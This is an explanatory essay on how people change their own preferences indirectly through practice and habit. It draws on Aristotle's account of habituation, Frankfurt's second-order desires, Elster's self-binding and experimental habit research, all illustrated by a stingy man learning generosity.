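# Changing one's own preferences through habit, practice and character training

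## What does it mean to change one's own preferences indirectly?

People change their preferences indirectly when their ordinary actions affect them in ways that change what they want. Aristotle treated this as a question about how people acquire virtues. Psychologists now study much of it as habit formation, and economists study it as a change in tastes. People can change in this way without intending to, or on purpose through practice.

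Suppose a stingy man thinks worse of himself for his stinginess and wishes he were generous. He passes a collection box for a night shelter on his way to work, and he decides to put a small sum in it every day. At first he dislikes doing it, but he keeps it up for a year. What might be different about him at the end?

Ordinary talk of "becoming generous" doesn't distinguish between at least three changes. A person may start to give without deliberating. They may come to enjoy giving. Or they may come to value giving for its own sake, so that they would still give even if it no longer benefited their character, reputation or mood.

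Any of these changes can happen without the others. If only the automatic giving develops, the man drops the coin and feels nothing, and if a colleague asked him an hour later, he would still say he'd rather have kept the money. Or he may come to enjoy giving the way some people enjoy betting on horses. He likes the moment, thinks it a bit of an indulgence, and decides each morning whether to allow himself it. He neither gives automatically nor thinks that giving matters. Or he may become convinced that it matters whether strangers have a bed for the night, and give for that reason, but still have to talk himself into it each time and find it painful.

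Feeling and readiness to act can even move in opposite directions. The English theologian Joseph Butler (1736), in *Of a State of Probation, as Intended for Moral Discipline and Improvement*, describes a man who makes a practice of seeking out and helping people in distress. The misery he meets affects him less and less, yet his benevolence, "considered not as a passion, but as a practical principle of action", grows stronger. Butler appealed to common experience and measured nothing, so his example supports the claim that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. He also wrote that accustoming ourselves to a course of action brings "a facility, readiness, and often pleasure", which implies that the pleasure doesn't always come.

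### Which of these is a change of preference?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent prefers X to Y. A preference in this sense is a standing tendency to rank one option above another, which the agent has even when not making a choice. A stingy man, for example, prefers keeping his money to giving it away even while he is asleep.

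Theorists disagree about what such a ranking is, and their answers affect whether the man at the box has changed his preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving out mental states. On that definition, the man's preference has changed once he reliably gives when he could have kept the money, whether he gives automatically, enjoys giving or values it. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, whereas choices are actions, so they can say that a man has come to give automatically while his preferences stayed the same. The mentalist view is more useful for this subject because a definition by choice cannot distinguish a man who has become generous from one who has only picked up a routine.

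The man gives on the first morning, so in some sense he must already prefer to. He prefers giving and becoming more generous to keeping the money and staying as he is. But he hopes to change a narrower preference, between giving and keeping the money when the effect on his character is left out. If after a year he still gives only because it is good for him, the training has not yet done what he wanted.

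Some authors deny that preferences change, and hold that only circumstances vary while the underlying preferences stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four arguments against this view. First, many successful explanations of behaviour, including models of habit formation and parental influence, assume that preferences change. Second, behaviour shifts with blood sugar, hormones and age. Third, most people can remember their own tastes changing. Fourth, notions such as self-restraint or the refinement of taste are hard to make sense of if preferences are fixed. The first two arguments are probably weaker than they look, because a rival model with fixed preferences may fit the same behaviour. The third is more persuasive, since an adult who has lost interest in a childhood game does not seem to have merely learned a new fact about it.

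A preference is one kind of disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way in certain circumstances. A habit is another kind, and psychologists use the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, define habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, because the person has learned to associate the cue with the action by repeating the action in its presence. For the stingy man, the cue is the collection box. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a habitual phone-checker who is trying to cut down. When a notification arrives, what this person does depends on whether the habit or the intention produces the stronger impulse at that moment. They therefore distinguish the habit from habitual behaviour, which is the action that follows if nothing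 stronger prevents it. Habit and intention often prompt the same action, since people usually form a habit by repeatedly doing what they intended to do.

Character is broader than either. It covers a person's settled dispositions to act, feel and value, and how these connect. Someone may put money in the same collection box every morning and still quarrel over his share of every restaurant bill. He has a habit of giving to that box but does not yet have a generous character.

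### Wanting to want

The stingy man starts with a desire about his own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Course notes from MIT define a first-order desire in this account as a desire for anything other than a desire, such as wanting a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually leads a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*.

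Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wants the craving not to move him, but takes the drug anyway. In a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt allows this addict to say that he is moved by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who may have conflicting desires about the drug but does not care which of them he acts on. He calls such a creature a wanton.

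The MIT notes describe a case close to the stingy man's. Someone might wish they wanted to give all their money to charity, because that desire would show them to be an excellent person, and yet be appalled at the idea of actually giving it all away. This is a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A stingy man could likewise want to feel generous while hoping to keep his money. The man at the collection box has gone further, because he has started to give. He also differs from the unwilling addict, who cannot make his actions match what he wants to want. The stingy man can already make himself act generously, at least in small amounts, but his desires don't yet match his actions.

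The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubted that a desire someone acquired by deciding to have it would be a real one. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car salesman makes himself prefer useless extras on cars because it helps him sell them. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers how he came to prefer them and declines to act on the preference, so Millgram argues that it was never genuine. A genuine preference brings commitments about what else the person has reason to think and do, and the salesman never acquired those.

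The objection is much stronger against some outcomes of the stingy man's year than against others. If he ends up with only a pleasant feeling at the box, he may well disregard it once he recalls that he trained himself to have it. If he has come to value other people having somewhere to sleep, he has acquired the sort of commitments Millgram asks for, and remembering how he got them need not make him lose them. He also still has his reason for wanting to be generous when the year is over, whereas the salesman's reason for wanting his preference ended with his job.

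### Practice, a pill and a mast

Suppose the man could skip the year at the box, take a pill tonight and wake up generous. The pill would be an explicit edit because it would act directly on whatever holds the preference, in his case the brain. Butler considered a similar possibility. He wrote that nobody knows how far effects equivalent to habits might be "wrought in us at once", but he put the question aside because people in fact form active habits by exercise.

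The pill and the practice would be different routes even if they produced exactly the same man. When he practices, he does what he hopes to end up wanting to do. The shelter gets each coin whether or not his character improves, and he can stop if by March he dislikes what he is turning into. The pill does good only through the change it causes, and it gives him no halfway point at which to reconsider. Speed doesn't reliably show which route someone is on. A pill that took a year to work would still be an edit, and a single gift would still count as indirect change if it moved the man so much that he wanted to give again. Some cases fall in between, such as the smoker in the MIT notes who pays a hypnotist to remove his desire for cigarettes. Hypnosis works through talk and attention, but its target is the desire itself.

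People can change their preferences indirectly without planning to. A clerk who hands out relief payments might take the job for the salary and find after some years that he has become generous with his own money. Repeated giving may have changed him by the same process as the stingy man, though he never intended it. Deliberate training adds a second-order desire and actions chosen to serve it. Butler thinks these must also be the right sort of actions. He says that talking well about virtue and "drawing fine pictures" of it may harden a person, because impressions weaken with repetition. He also holds that outward acts form a habit of charity only so far as they proceed from a principle of charity, so a man who gives to impress his colleagues isn't practising charity. The stingy man is better placed, because Butler counts a sincere effort to impress virtue on one's own mind as a virtuous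 act.

Self-binding is a different strategy, though people who want to control their future conduct often combine it with practice. The standard example is from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question arises only because the ropes don't change his desire to go to the Sirens, which is as strong as any unbound man's would be.

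The social theorist Jon Elster defined the idea precisely, and Bruno Verbeek restates his definition. Let *S* be the set of options a person will have tomorrow if he does nothing today, and *S′* the set he will have if he acts today. He binds himself when *S′* is a proper subset of *S*, meaning that his action removes at least one option and adds none. The stingy man would do this by giving his bank an irrevocable order to pay the shelter every month. He could still be exactly as stingy at the end of the year as at the start.

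Elster (2009), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use to do it. Here the reason is the reluctance the man expects to feel tomorrow, and the device is the bank order. Practice acts on the reluctance itself. A single arrangement can both restrict his options and act on his reluctance. Suppose the man gives a friend a hundred pounds, which the friend will keep if the man ever misses a day. He can no longer skip the box and get his money back, but he still has to walk up to the box each morning and give.

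### Two meanings of "habituation"

Philosophers call the stingy man's method habituation, in Aristotle's sense of acquiring a character trait by repeatedly acting as someone with that trait would act. Biologists use the same word for a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies in healthy people, quotes the standard definition from 2009, which excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. This kind of habituation tends to wear off. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* lists spontaneous recovery among its hallmarks, meaning that the response at least partly returns once the stimulus has been absent for long enough. We would not say the stingy man had acquired a generous character if his generosity disappeared whenever he took a break from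 practising it.

The meanings are unrelated, but both processes can happen in one person. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which animals could poke their snouts into a hole to switch on a light for five seconds. They poked most in the first six minutes of each half-hour session and less after that, as the light became less rewarding. If something similar happens with thanks from the shelter's volunteers, the man's pleasure in being thanked may fade while giving becomes easier for him. This is a guess, since a decline over half an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about what happens over a year.

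### Where acting ends and changing oneself begins

The example of the stingy man makes the subject look simpler than it is, because he has stated his aim. Butler thought that the progress of a habit might be "so gradual, as to be imperceptible in its steps", and giving away a single coin may make no detectable difference. But if each gift slightly changes the giver, then presumably every other action, such as refusing to give, answering a notification or disputing a bill, also slightly changes the person who does it. "Changing one's own preferences" would then describe everything that anyone does.

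The obvious ways of narrowing the phrase have problems. Counting only intended changes leaves out the relief clerk, who may have changed as much as the stingy man did. If we count only large effects, we leave out each of the stingy man's gifts, although together they may have made him a different person. Asking whether he is engaged in self-modification doesn't help much either, because people disagree about what that term covers. When he puts money in the box, the same act may also change what he will want next year.

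## How, according to Aristotle, does doing just acts make a person just?

The *Nicomachean Ethics*, by the Greek philosopher Aristotle (fourth century BC), gives the best-known account of how actions like the stingy man's change the person who does them. Aristotle says he is inquiring "in order to become good", since otherwise the inquiry would be pointless.

Aristotle thinks people acquire intellectual virtues, such as understanding, mainly through teaching, and virtues of character, such as justice and courage, through habit. The stingy man lacks the virtue of character that W. D. Ross translates as "liberality". It is the right disposition toward giving and taking money, and it lies between prodigality and meanness. Aristotle calls people mean when they care more about wealth than they ought to, so the stingy man's fault lies partly in what he wants.

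In Book 2, chapter 1, Aristotle argues that nobody has the virtues of character by nature, because training can change people's character but can't change what a thing does by nature. A stone naturally moves downwards, and throwing it up ten thousand times would not train it to rise. People have sight before they use it, but they learn to be just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. Practice can also make people worse, since those who keep building badly become bad builders.

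Practicing a virtue makes a person better able to keep practicing it. Eating well and exerting oneself make a person strong, and a strong person is best able to do both. In the same way, Aristotle says, people become temperate by abstaining from pleasures and are then most able to abstain. If so, a year of giving small gifts should make the stingy man more able to give larger ones.

### What practice is supposed to produce

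In chapter 5 Aristotle asks what kind of thing a virtue is, and considers three candidates. A passion is a feeling, such as anger or fear. A faculty is the capacity to have that feeling. A state of character (*hexis*) is what makes someone stand well or badly towards the feeling. Someone who gets angry too violently or too weakly stands badly towards anger. When someone asks the stingy man for money, the reluctance he feels is a passion, and his settled tendency to feel it whenever he is asked is a hexis.

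Aristotle concludes that virtues are states of character by ruling out passions and faculties. We don't praise or blame people simply for feeling a passion such as fear, and they feel it without choosing to, whereas virtues involve choice. Faculties come to us by nature, and nobody is good or bad just for having one.

Some translators have rendered *hexis* as "habit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* rejects this on the ground that a hexis is an active condition in which a person holds himself. It illustrates mere habit with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly trained him to lecture from one corner of the room by smiling when he approached it and frowning when he moved away. Skinner acquired a habit, but it revealed nothing about his character. The article probably overstates the point when it calls a hexis "pretty much the opposite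 of a habit", because Aristotle derives the virtues from habit. But he treats habit as the cause, and the state it produces includes feelings and choices. If the stingy man ends the year dropping his coin without a thought, he has a habit in the psychologists' sense but not yet the virtue.

Aristotle proposes in chapter 3 that a man can tell which state he has formed by how the act feels. A man who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he is glad to do so and self-indulgent if it annoys him. The standard for courage is a little lower, since the brave man stands his ground with delight "or at least is not pained". By this test, a man who has given money every day for a year is still stingy if giving still pains him.

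### The puzzle about doing just acts

In chapter 4 Aristotle raises an objection to his own theory. It can be set out like this:

1. Practice can make people just only if people who are not yet just can do just acts.
2. Anyone who does just acts is already just, as anyone who follows the laws of grammar is already a grammarian.
3. So people who are not yet just cannot do just acts, and practice cannot make anyone just.

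The conclusion follows from the premises, so Aristotle has to reject one of them, and he rejects the second. He starts with grammar, the example meant to support that premise. Someone can produce a correct sentence by luck, or because another person told him what to write. He is a grammarian only if he produces it from his own knowledge of grammar, so a correct sentence doesn't prove that he is one.

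Aristotle then adds that virtues require more than crafts do. A well-made house is good whatever the builder was thinking, but a person who does what justice requires acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

On his first morning at the box, the stingy man fully meets only the first condition. He knows that he is giving money to a night shelter. He chooses to give, but he does so to become generous rather than for its own sake, and his generosity is not yet firm. He has done what a generous man would do, though not in the way a generous man would do it, and Aristotle's theory requires only this for practice to begin.

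Scholars usually take the puzzle to be that virtue has to come before virtuous action, which would leave a learner unable to start. Hampson (2021), in *Aristotle on the Necessity of Habituation*, instead thinks the opponent assumes that being virtuous is nothing more than doing virtuous acts, so Aristotle has to defend the need for practice. If a generous man is simply a man who gives, then a stingy man becomes generous when he gives away his first coin, and he needs no more practice. Aristotle's reply works on either reading, because on both he can point to something missing from the stingy man's first act of giving.

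Kamtekar argues in *Aristotle contra Plato on the Voluntariness of Vice* that Aristotle also uses the distinction between doing generous acts and having a generous character in Book 3, against Plato's view that vice is involuntary. The distinction may be less clear than the three conditions suggest. *Virtue, habituation, and voluntariness* (2026) criticises a more recent interpretation by Kamtekar for leaving no room for virtuous actions done out of character. Suppose the stingy man hears of a friend's bad luck and hands over a week's wages, thinking only of the friend. He seems to have chosen the act for its own sake, though he lacks a firmly generous character and may well be stingy again soon.

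### Where does the new motive come from?

Aristotle has shown that practice can start, but he doesn't explain how it leads to choosing well and having a firm character, which he says "result from often doing just and temperate acts". It is easy to see how repetition could make a disposition firm, but much harder to see how it could change someone's reason for acting. A man who gives every day to improve himself might end up very firmly disposed to give for that same reason.

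Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, makes the gap more precise by dividing the three conditions into five things that a virtuous person has:

- the ability to tell which acts are virtuous
- an understanding of why they are virtuous
- a desire to do them for their own sake
- a disposition to do them
- a disposition to have the right feelings

Practice clearly helps with the disposition to act. Aristotle says that understanding comes from teaching, and he suggests in the *Politics* that music trains the feelings. But Curzer finds it mysterious how people acquire the ability to recognise virtuous acts and the desire to do them for their own sake. The stingy man can already recognise some generous acts, so his main problem is acquiring the desire.

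In *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) argues that learners acquire the desire to do virtuous acts by coming to enjoy them. Someone tells them which acts are noble, meaning admirable and worth doing in themselves. They take this on trust and do the acts, and by coming to enjoy them they discover for themselves that what they were told is true. At this stage they know *that* the acts are noble, but they still need to learn *why*. In Burnyeat's example, someone who has learned to share gladly can mean more by "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings with others" than someone who has only been told it.

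Burnyeat's account explains why the stingy man needs a year of giving at the box and not just five minutes with the shelter's leaflet. He has to come to enjoy giving for what is good about it. Enjoying the volunteers' thanks doesn't count, because it teaches him only that thanks are pleasant.

In *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason*, Müller thinks people can choose a virtuous act for itself without enjoying it, because Aristotle's brave man will choose a brave act even when he finds it painful. If so, learning to enjoy virtuous acts can't be a necessary part of learning to choose them for themselves. It is still natural to link the two, since in Müller's example of someone who goes to the opera with no ulterior motive, the choice seems to make sense only if the person enjoys opera.

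Curzer thinks doing just acts makes a person just through pain. He objects that learners mostly don't enjoy virtuous acts. They need training because their feelings are still wrong. Someone who loves money too much, for example, doesn't enjoy giving the right amount. Skiing and chess tend to become fun as people get better at them, but Curzer denies that virtue is like this, since many people can act well and still dislike it.

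He considers the reply that someone who is partly virtuous will get a little pleasure from acting well, and answers that the pleasure would have to outweigh the pain. This seems too strict. A walker with blisters can learn that a view is worth seeing even if the day was unpleasant overall, and the stingy man might notice some satisfaction in giving a gift that he mostly resents.

A harder objection to meet is that if learners enjoy the act as virtuous people do, they enjoy it because they already value it for itself, so the enjoyment can't explain how they came to value it. Burnyeat, who declines to separate enjoying the act from coming to value it, could answer that they are a single process. But then he would have described the change without explaining what starts it.

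Curzer proposes that people improve through pain, and he finds a sequence of stages in Aristotle. Most people begin by avoiding bad acts because they fear punishment. Some of them internalise the punishment, start to feel ashamed, and so come to want to act well for its own sake. Through shame about particular acts, they learn which acts are wrong. They still often fail to do what they have chosen, and regret over these failures leads them to form habits of right action. Regret about their feelings may then help correct those feelings too. Finally, they learn the reasons through teaching. Curzer admits that attributing these stages to Aristotle is somewhat speculative.

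The stingy man started giving because he thought worse of himself for not giving, so this fits the beginning of his story better than Burnyeat's account does. He has now reached what Aristotle calls continence, which means acting rightly against a contrary desire, but his feelings still need to change. Regret can explain why he goes back to the box each morning, but it is less clear why regretting his reluctance should make him less reluctant. Custom might, because Aristotle says in Book 10 that a hard way of living stops being painful once it has become customary. But a man may stop minding a gift without caring more about the people who benefit from it. And if he gives mainly to escape shame, he still isn't giving for its own sake.

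On both accounts, the stingy man's original motive, self-improvement, seems to be an obstacle. *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle* (Hampson, 2022) argues that learners don't need virtuous motives to acquire virtuous dispositions. Doing virtuous acts, Hampson argues, makes possible a discovery that can transform what motivates the learner. Watching others doesn't offer the same discovery, because an observer has a different perspective from the person acting.

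The stingy man has probably seen hundreds of people put money in that box. When he does it himself, he might find that by lunchtime he doesn't miss the money, or that on cold nights he has begun to wonder whether the shelter is full. He could learn this even if he first gave out of vanity. Joseph Butler would have disagreed, since he required the acts to proceed from charity. Hampson's view has the advantage that people who badly need to improve can start.

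But the learner might equally discover that giving is a nuisance and that he enjoys being thanked. This kind of account has to explain why practice would draw his attention to what is good about giving. Burnyeat's adviser, who tells the learner what is noble before he acts, would help here, and is compatible with Hampson's claim about motives.

It also matters whether the learner makes his own decisions. Makin (2013), in *Aristotelian Habits*, allows that practice may begin under someone else's direction but argues that it can't stay that way. He describes a sullen parent who changes nappies exactly as instructed, has no interest in looking after the child, and doesn't become a better parent by repeating the task. By the same reasoning, a standing bank order to the shelter wouldn't improve the stingy man's character after the day he signed it.

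Makin then finds a difficulty especially awkward for people who train themselves on purpose. A decision in Aristotle's sense comes from working out how to achieve a goal, and nobody can decide on an act as a way to achieve a goal they know it won't achieve. A general who knows that an advance will lose the battle can't choose it as his way of winning. Yet learners must often act on decisions while knowing that they won't act well. Makin answers that learners usually don't see how far they fall short, so they can still make real decisions.

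Perhaps the stingy man needs this useful blindness only about the act in front of him. He started out by admitting that he was stingy, but he can still believe that giving a coin today is a good way to help the shelter, and decide on that basis.

In *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, Harley argues against "intellectualist" readings, which hold that habituation engages reason and teaches the learner to recognise noble acts and enjoy their nobility. If Harley is right, the man might finish his year at the box with better-trained feelings and still have to learn in some other way what makes giving noble. *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* takes nearly the opposite view, describing habituation as activity that can develop many psychological capacities and calling the label "non-rational" misleading. Aristotle's remarks are too brief to settle this, but his comparison with builders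 gives some support to this second view, since an apprentice who never thought about what he was doing would learn very little building.

### Straightening bent wood

The stingy man has to judge how much to give. Aristotle says in Book 2, chapter 9, that anyone can give or spend money, but that it is hard to give the right amount to the right person, at the right time and with the right motive. He therefore offers advice for people who can't hit the mean directly.

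Aristotle advises people who aim at the mean to first keep away from whichever extreme is more opposed to it. They should then use what gives them pleasure and pain to find out which way they lean, and drag themselves towards the contrary extreme, "as people do in straightening sticks that are bent". They should be especially suspicious of pleasure, because nobody judges it impartially.

For the stingy man this means giving more than feels right. His sense of how much is enough is part of his fault, so if he gives until it feels generous, he will stop too early. A gift he barely notices may not change him at all. The comparison also suggests why he shouldn't aim at the correct amount, since a stick bent only as far as straight will usually spring back when released.

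A mean man who practises giving may overshoot and become a spendthrift. Aristotle warns that excess destroys a virtue just as deficiency does, in the same way that too much exercise ruins a person's strength. He gives no rule for when to stop, and says that such decisions depend on perception of the particular case. But in Book 4 he says that a prodigal man will reach the right state if he is treated with care, whereas meanness is incurable. If that is true, a mean man who has to risk giving too much or too little should risk giving too much.

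According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a habit of yielding to impulse and an opposite habit of suppressing it can cancel each other out, but this leaves a person neutral, not yet virtuous. On this view, the opposite habit removes an obstacle to virtue. A man who no longer clings to his money is free to consider who needs it, but he still has to do so.

### Is it too late for the stingy man?

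Aristotle says that meanness is incurable, which would mean that a stingy person can't train himself to be generous. His reasons are that old age and every kind of disability seem to make people mean, and that meanness is more innate than prodigality, since most people like getting money better than giving it away. Neither reason shows that a particular mean person can't change. The first only concerns what makes people mean. If the second meant that meanness is fixed in us as the tendency to fall is fixed in a stone, it would conflict with his claim that nature adapts us to receive the virtues. It is more plausible that he thought meanness was common and hard to change.

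Aristotle puts great weight on upbringing. In Book 2 he says that the habits people form from their youth make "a very great difference, or rather all the difference". He also holds that only people with good habits can profit from lectures on ethics. In Book 10 he adds that emotions seem to yield to force and not to argument, and that people's characters must already have some kinship with virtue before anyone can persuade them. He therefore wants laws to regulate how the young live. Adults can't change how they were brought up. The philosopher Julia Annas, quoted in Sanderse (2023), writes that "I cannot choose to learn from scratch", because learning starts before the learner can be critical.

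Practice still matters for adults. Aristotle says that the right nurture in youth is not enough and that people must keep up the same practices when they are grown up. His advice about bent wood would also be pointless if his readers couldn't change, and only someone fairly mature could follow it, since it requires them to study their own inclinations. Makin gives the modern example of new parents, who lack the virtues of a parent when their child is born. Many acquire those virtues by looking after the child. Makin admits that this looks un-Aristotelian, but says that a theory that couldn't accommodate such cases would begin to lose its philosophical interest for him.

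The word "incurable" may also not rule out change. Di Muzio (2000), in *Aristotle on Improving One's Character*, argues against most interpreters that Aristotle does not think vicious people must stay vicious. On this reading, when Aristotle calls self-indulgent people incurable, he means that outside influences such as persuasion and punishment can't change them. Di Muzio's argument is about self-indulgent people and may not extend to people who are mean with money. If it does, a mean man who decides for himself to change is in a better position than one whose family pressures him to.

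The stingy man also has the advantage of regretting his stinginess. Curzer relies on a passage where Aristotle explains that the self-indulgent man is incurable because he stands by his choices and has no regrets, while the man who fails to live up to his choices has regrets and is curable. The stingy man evidently had enough of an upbringing to find his stinginess shameful, which is probably the kinship with virtue that Aristotle asks for. A contented miser would be much harder to change, and he would also have no reason to start putting money in the box.

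Aristotle would have expected the stingy man to need help. He thought that the community should take charge of upbringing and complained that nearly every city except Sparta neglected it. Where the community fails, Aristotle says, it seems right for each man to help his children and friends towards virtue. A friend could hold the stingy man to the practice while it is still unpleasant, as the law does with the young, and tell him when a gift that feels extravagant is rather small.

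## What changes in a person when an action becomes a habit?

Suppose the stingy man keeps going to the collection box, perhaps with a friend to hold him to it. Aristotle mainly wanted to know how this changes his motives and feelings. Psychologists who study habit ask the narrower question of how giving comes to need less deliberation.

A man who starts giving to a donation box each morning has to remember the box on the first day, decide to stop and look for a coin. Lally et al. (2010) write in *How are habits formed* that doing anything for the first time takes planning and attention, even if the person makes the plan only moments before. In learning theory, the box is the stimulus, giving is the response, and whatever the man hopes to achieve is the outcome. At first he gives because of the outcome, but each time he gives at the same box, he also strengthens a direct link between stimulus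 and response. Once that link is strong enough, the sight of the box can prompt him to give without any thought of the outcome.

This happens only if the situation stays much the same. If the man gave just as often but to a different collector on a different street each day, no single cue would be there every time to prompt him.

It is less clear whether the stingy man also needs a reward. Behaviourists such as Clark Hull held that repetition strengthens a habit only if a reward follows the action. Lally and colleagues think that an action people find rewarding in itself may become a habit without any added reward. The stingy man dislikes giving at first, so he might form the habit more slowly than someone who repeats a pleasant action, or not at all.

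As an action becomes a habit, it becomes more automatic, a quality psychologists call automaticity. An automatic action may take little mental effort, and the person may not notice it, intend it or be able to control it, but it needn't have all of these features. Gardner and colleagues distinguish starting an action automatically from carrying it out automatically. Someone may decide to take a shower and then wash without thinking, or get into the shower without deciding to and then wash with great care. A complicated action can therefore start from habit even if the person has to think about how to do it.

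### The devaluation test

A rat that presses a lever because it wants food looks just like a rat that presses from habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a way to tell them apart in the early 1980s, and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less desirable. The rat may get as many as it can eat, or the experimenter may follow the pellets with a drug that causes nausea.
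3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The lever must deliver no pellets during the test because a rat that tasted one could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, the rat can refrain from pressing only if it remembers what pressing used to produce and no longer wants it.

After moderate training, rats pressed the lever less once the food had been devalued, but after extensive training they kept pressing. The extra practice had made their behaviour less responsive to what they wanted.

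A rat might also press less because it is full, and experimenters now control for this. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice earned one flavour of a liquid food by pressing a lever. They drank that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other one, so they were responding to the value of that particular food.

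Habit formation depends on the choices and rewards available during training, as well as the amount of practice. Rats that can choose between two responses during training may stay sensitive to the outcome even after extensive training. Habits also form more readily when a reward becomes available after some time has passed than when each lever press has its own chance of earning one. This is probably because pressing twice as often in the first case doesn't bring twice as much food, so the rat has less evidence that its pressing matters.

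In the best-known human version, David Neal and colleagues gave people fresh or stale popcorn and measured how much they ate. As Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema kept eating it there even when it was stale. They ate less of the stale popcorn if they watched in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand. People with weaker habits ate less of it in the cinema too.

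People with strong popcorn habits don't seem to be just less fussy about popcorn, because they should then have eaten the stale popcorn in the meeting room as well. The result is good evidence that a familiar situation can keep people doing something after it has stopped being worth doing. It is weaker evidence about how repetition produces this effect, because the participants already had their habits when the study began.

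### Why is it so hard to give people a habit in a laboratory?

To show that repetition causes the effect, experimenters have to create a new habit. By 2018, only one published experiment had done this in people by training them for longer. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat their fill of one snack. Afterward, people who had trained for three days pressed more for that snack than people who had trained for one day.

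De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such an effect in five experiments, with about 300 participants in all, and failed each time. In one, students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an unpleasant electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and showed the signals again. Students acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer practice didn't make this more likely. Another experiment used loud noises instead of shocks, and a third used coins worth points. The last two repeated Tricomi's procedure with larger groups.

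Perhaps three days is too short. De Wit and colleagues also suggest that healthy adults may form the link but easily override it when they are paying attention. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made the link harder to override. The test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak deliberate control, because either could make someone keep responding. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, and de Wit and colleagues think the cause may be poor deliberate control rather than excessive habit.

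Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports success with a phone game that people played in daily life. Those who trained longer became less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players practiced more and earned more rewards but were more likely to remain goal-directed, which is hard to explain if habit depends on repetition alone. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports that another long period of phone training produced no clear difference between groups, and questions whether devaluation is a good measure of habit.

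Other researchers have looked for faults in the tests. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that experimenters sometimes fail to make the outcome undesirable enough. A participant who still quite likes the snack has a good reason to keep pressing, which the experimenter will mistake for habit. This is mainly a problem for experiments that seem to have found habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined the main alternative test, in which the experimenter changes the rules so that responding prevents the reward, and found it no better at detecting habits.

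Experimenters have had more success when they looked for slips. In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (2025), 31 people practised a sequence of twelve finger presses over two days without being told there was a sequence. When the experimenters left out one item, people sometimes pressed the missing key anyway, and did so more often after more practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, although the experimenters had to exclude roughly half the participants in one version and 30% in another. The type of test seems to matter a good deal. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation with a task in which people had to give new responses to familiar signals, and found that the two gave different results when people had to respond quickly.

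These slips do happen, but mostly in how people carry out an action they have already begun. A pianist whose fingers play the old version of a passage still decided to sit down at the piano. We would need a different experiment to show that the stingy man would walk up to the box after losing his reason to give.

### What the 66 days measure

People often say that a habit takes 66 days to form. The number comes from a study by Lally and colleagues, who recruited 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students. Each chose something healthy to do once a day, linked to a regular daily event, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. For 84 days they were supposed to log on each day to report whether they had done it and rate statements such as "I do without thinking". Seven of these ratings made up an automaticity score from 0 to 42.

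Lally and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

$$y = a - b e^{-cx}$$

Here $y$ is the automaticity score and $x$ is the day of the study. The constant $a$ is the plateau that the score approaches, $b$ is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and $c$ sets how quickly the person closes that distance. The median values were $a = 35$, $b = 30$ and $c = 0.042$. Someone with these values would start at 5, gain about 17 points by day 20, and gain only about 7 more over the next 20 days.

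The curve never quite reaches its plateau, so Lally and colleagues calculated when each person would get 95% of the way to it. Setting $y = 0.95a$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = -\frac{\ln(a/20b)}{c}$$

With the median values, this comes to about 68 days. The median of the individual results was 66 days, and they ranged from 18 to 254.

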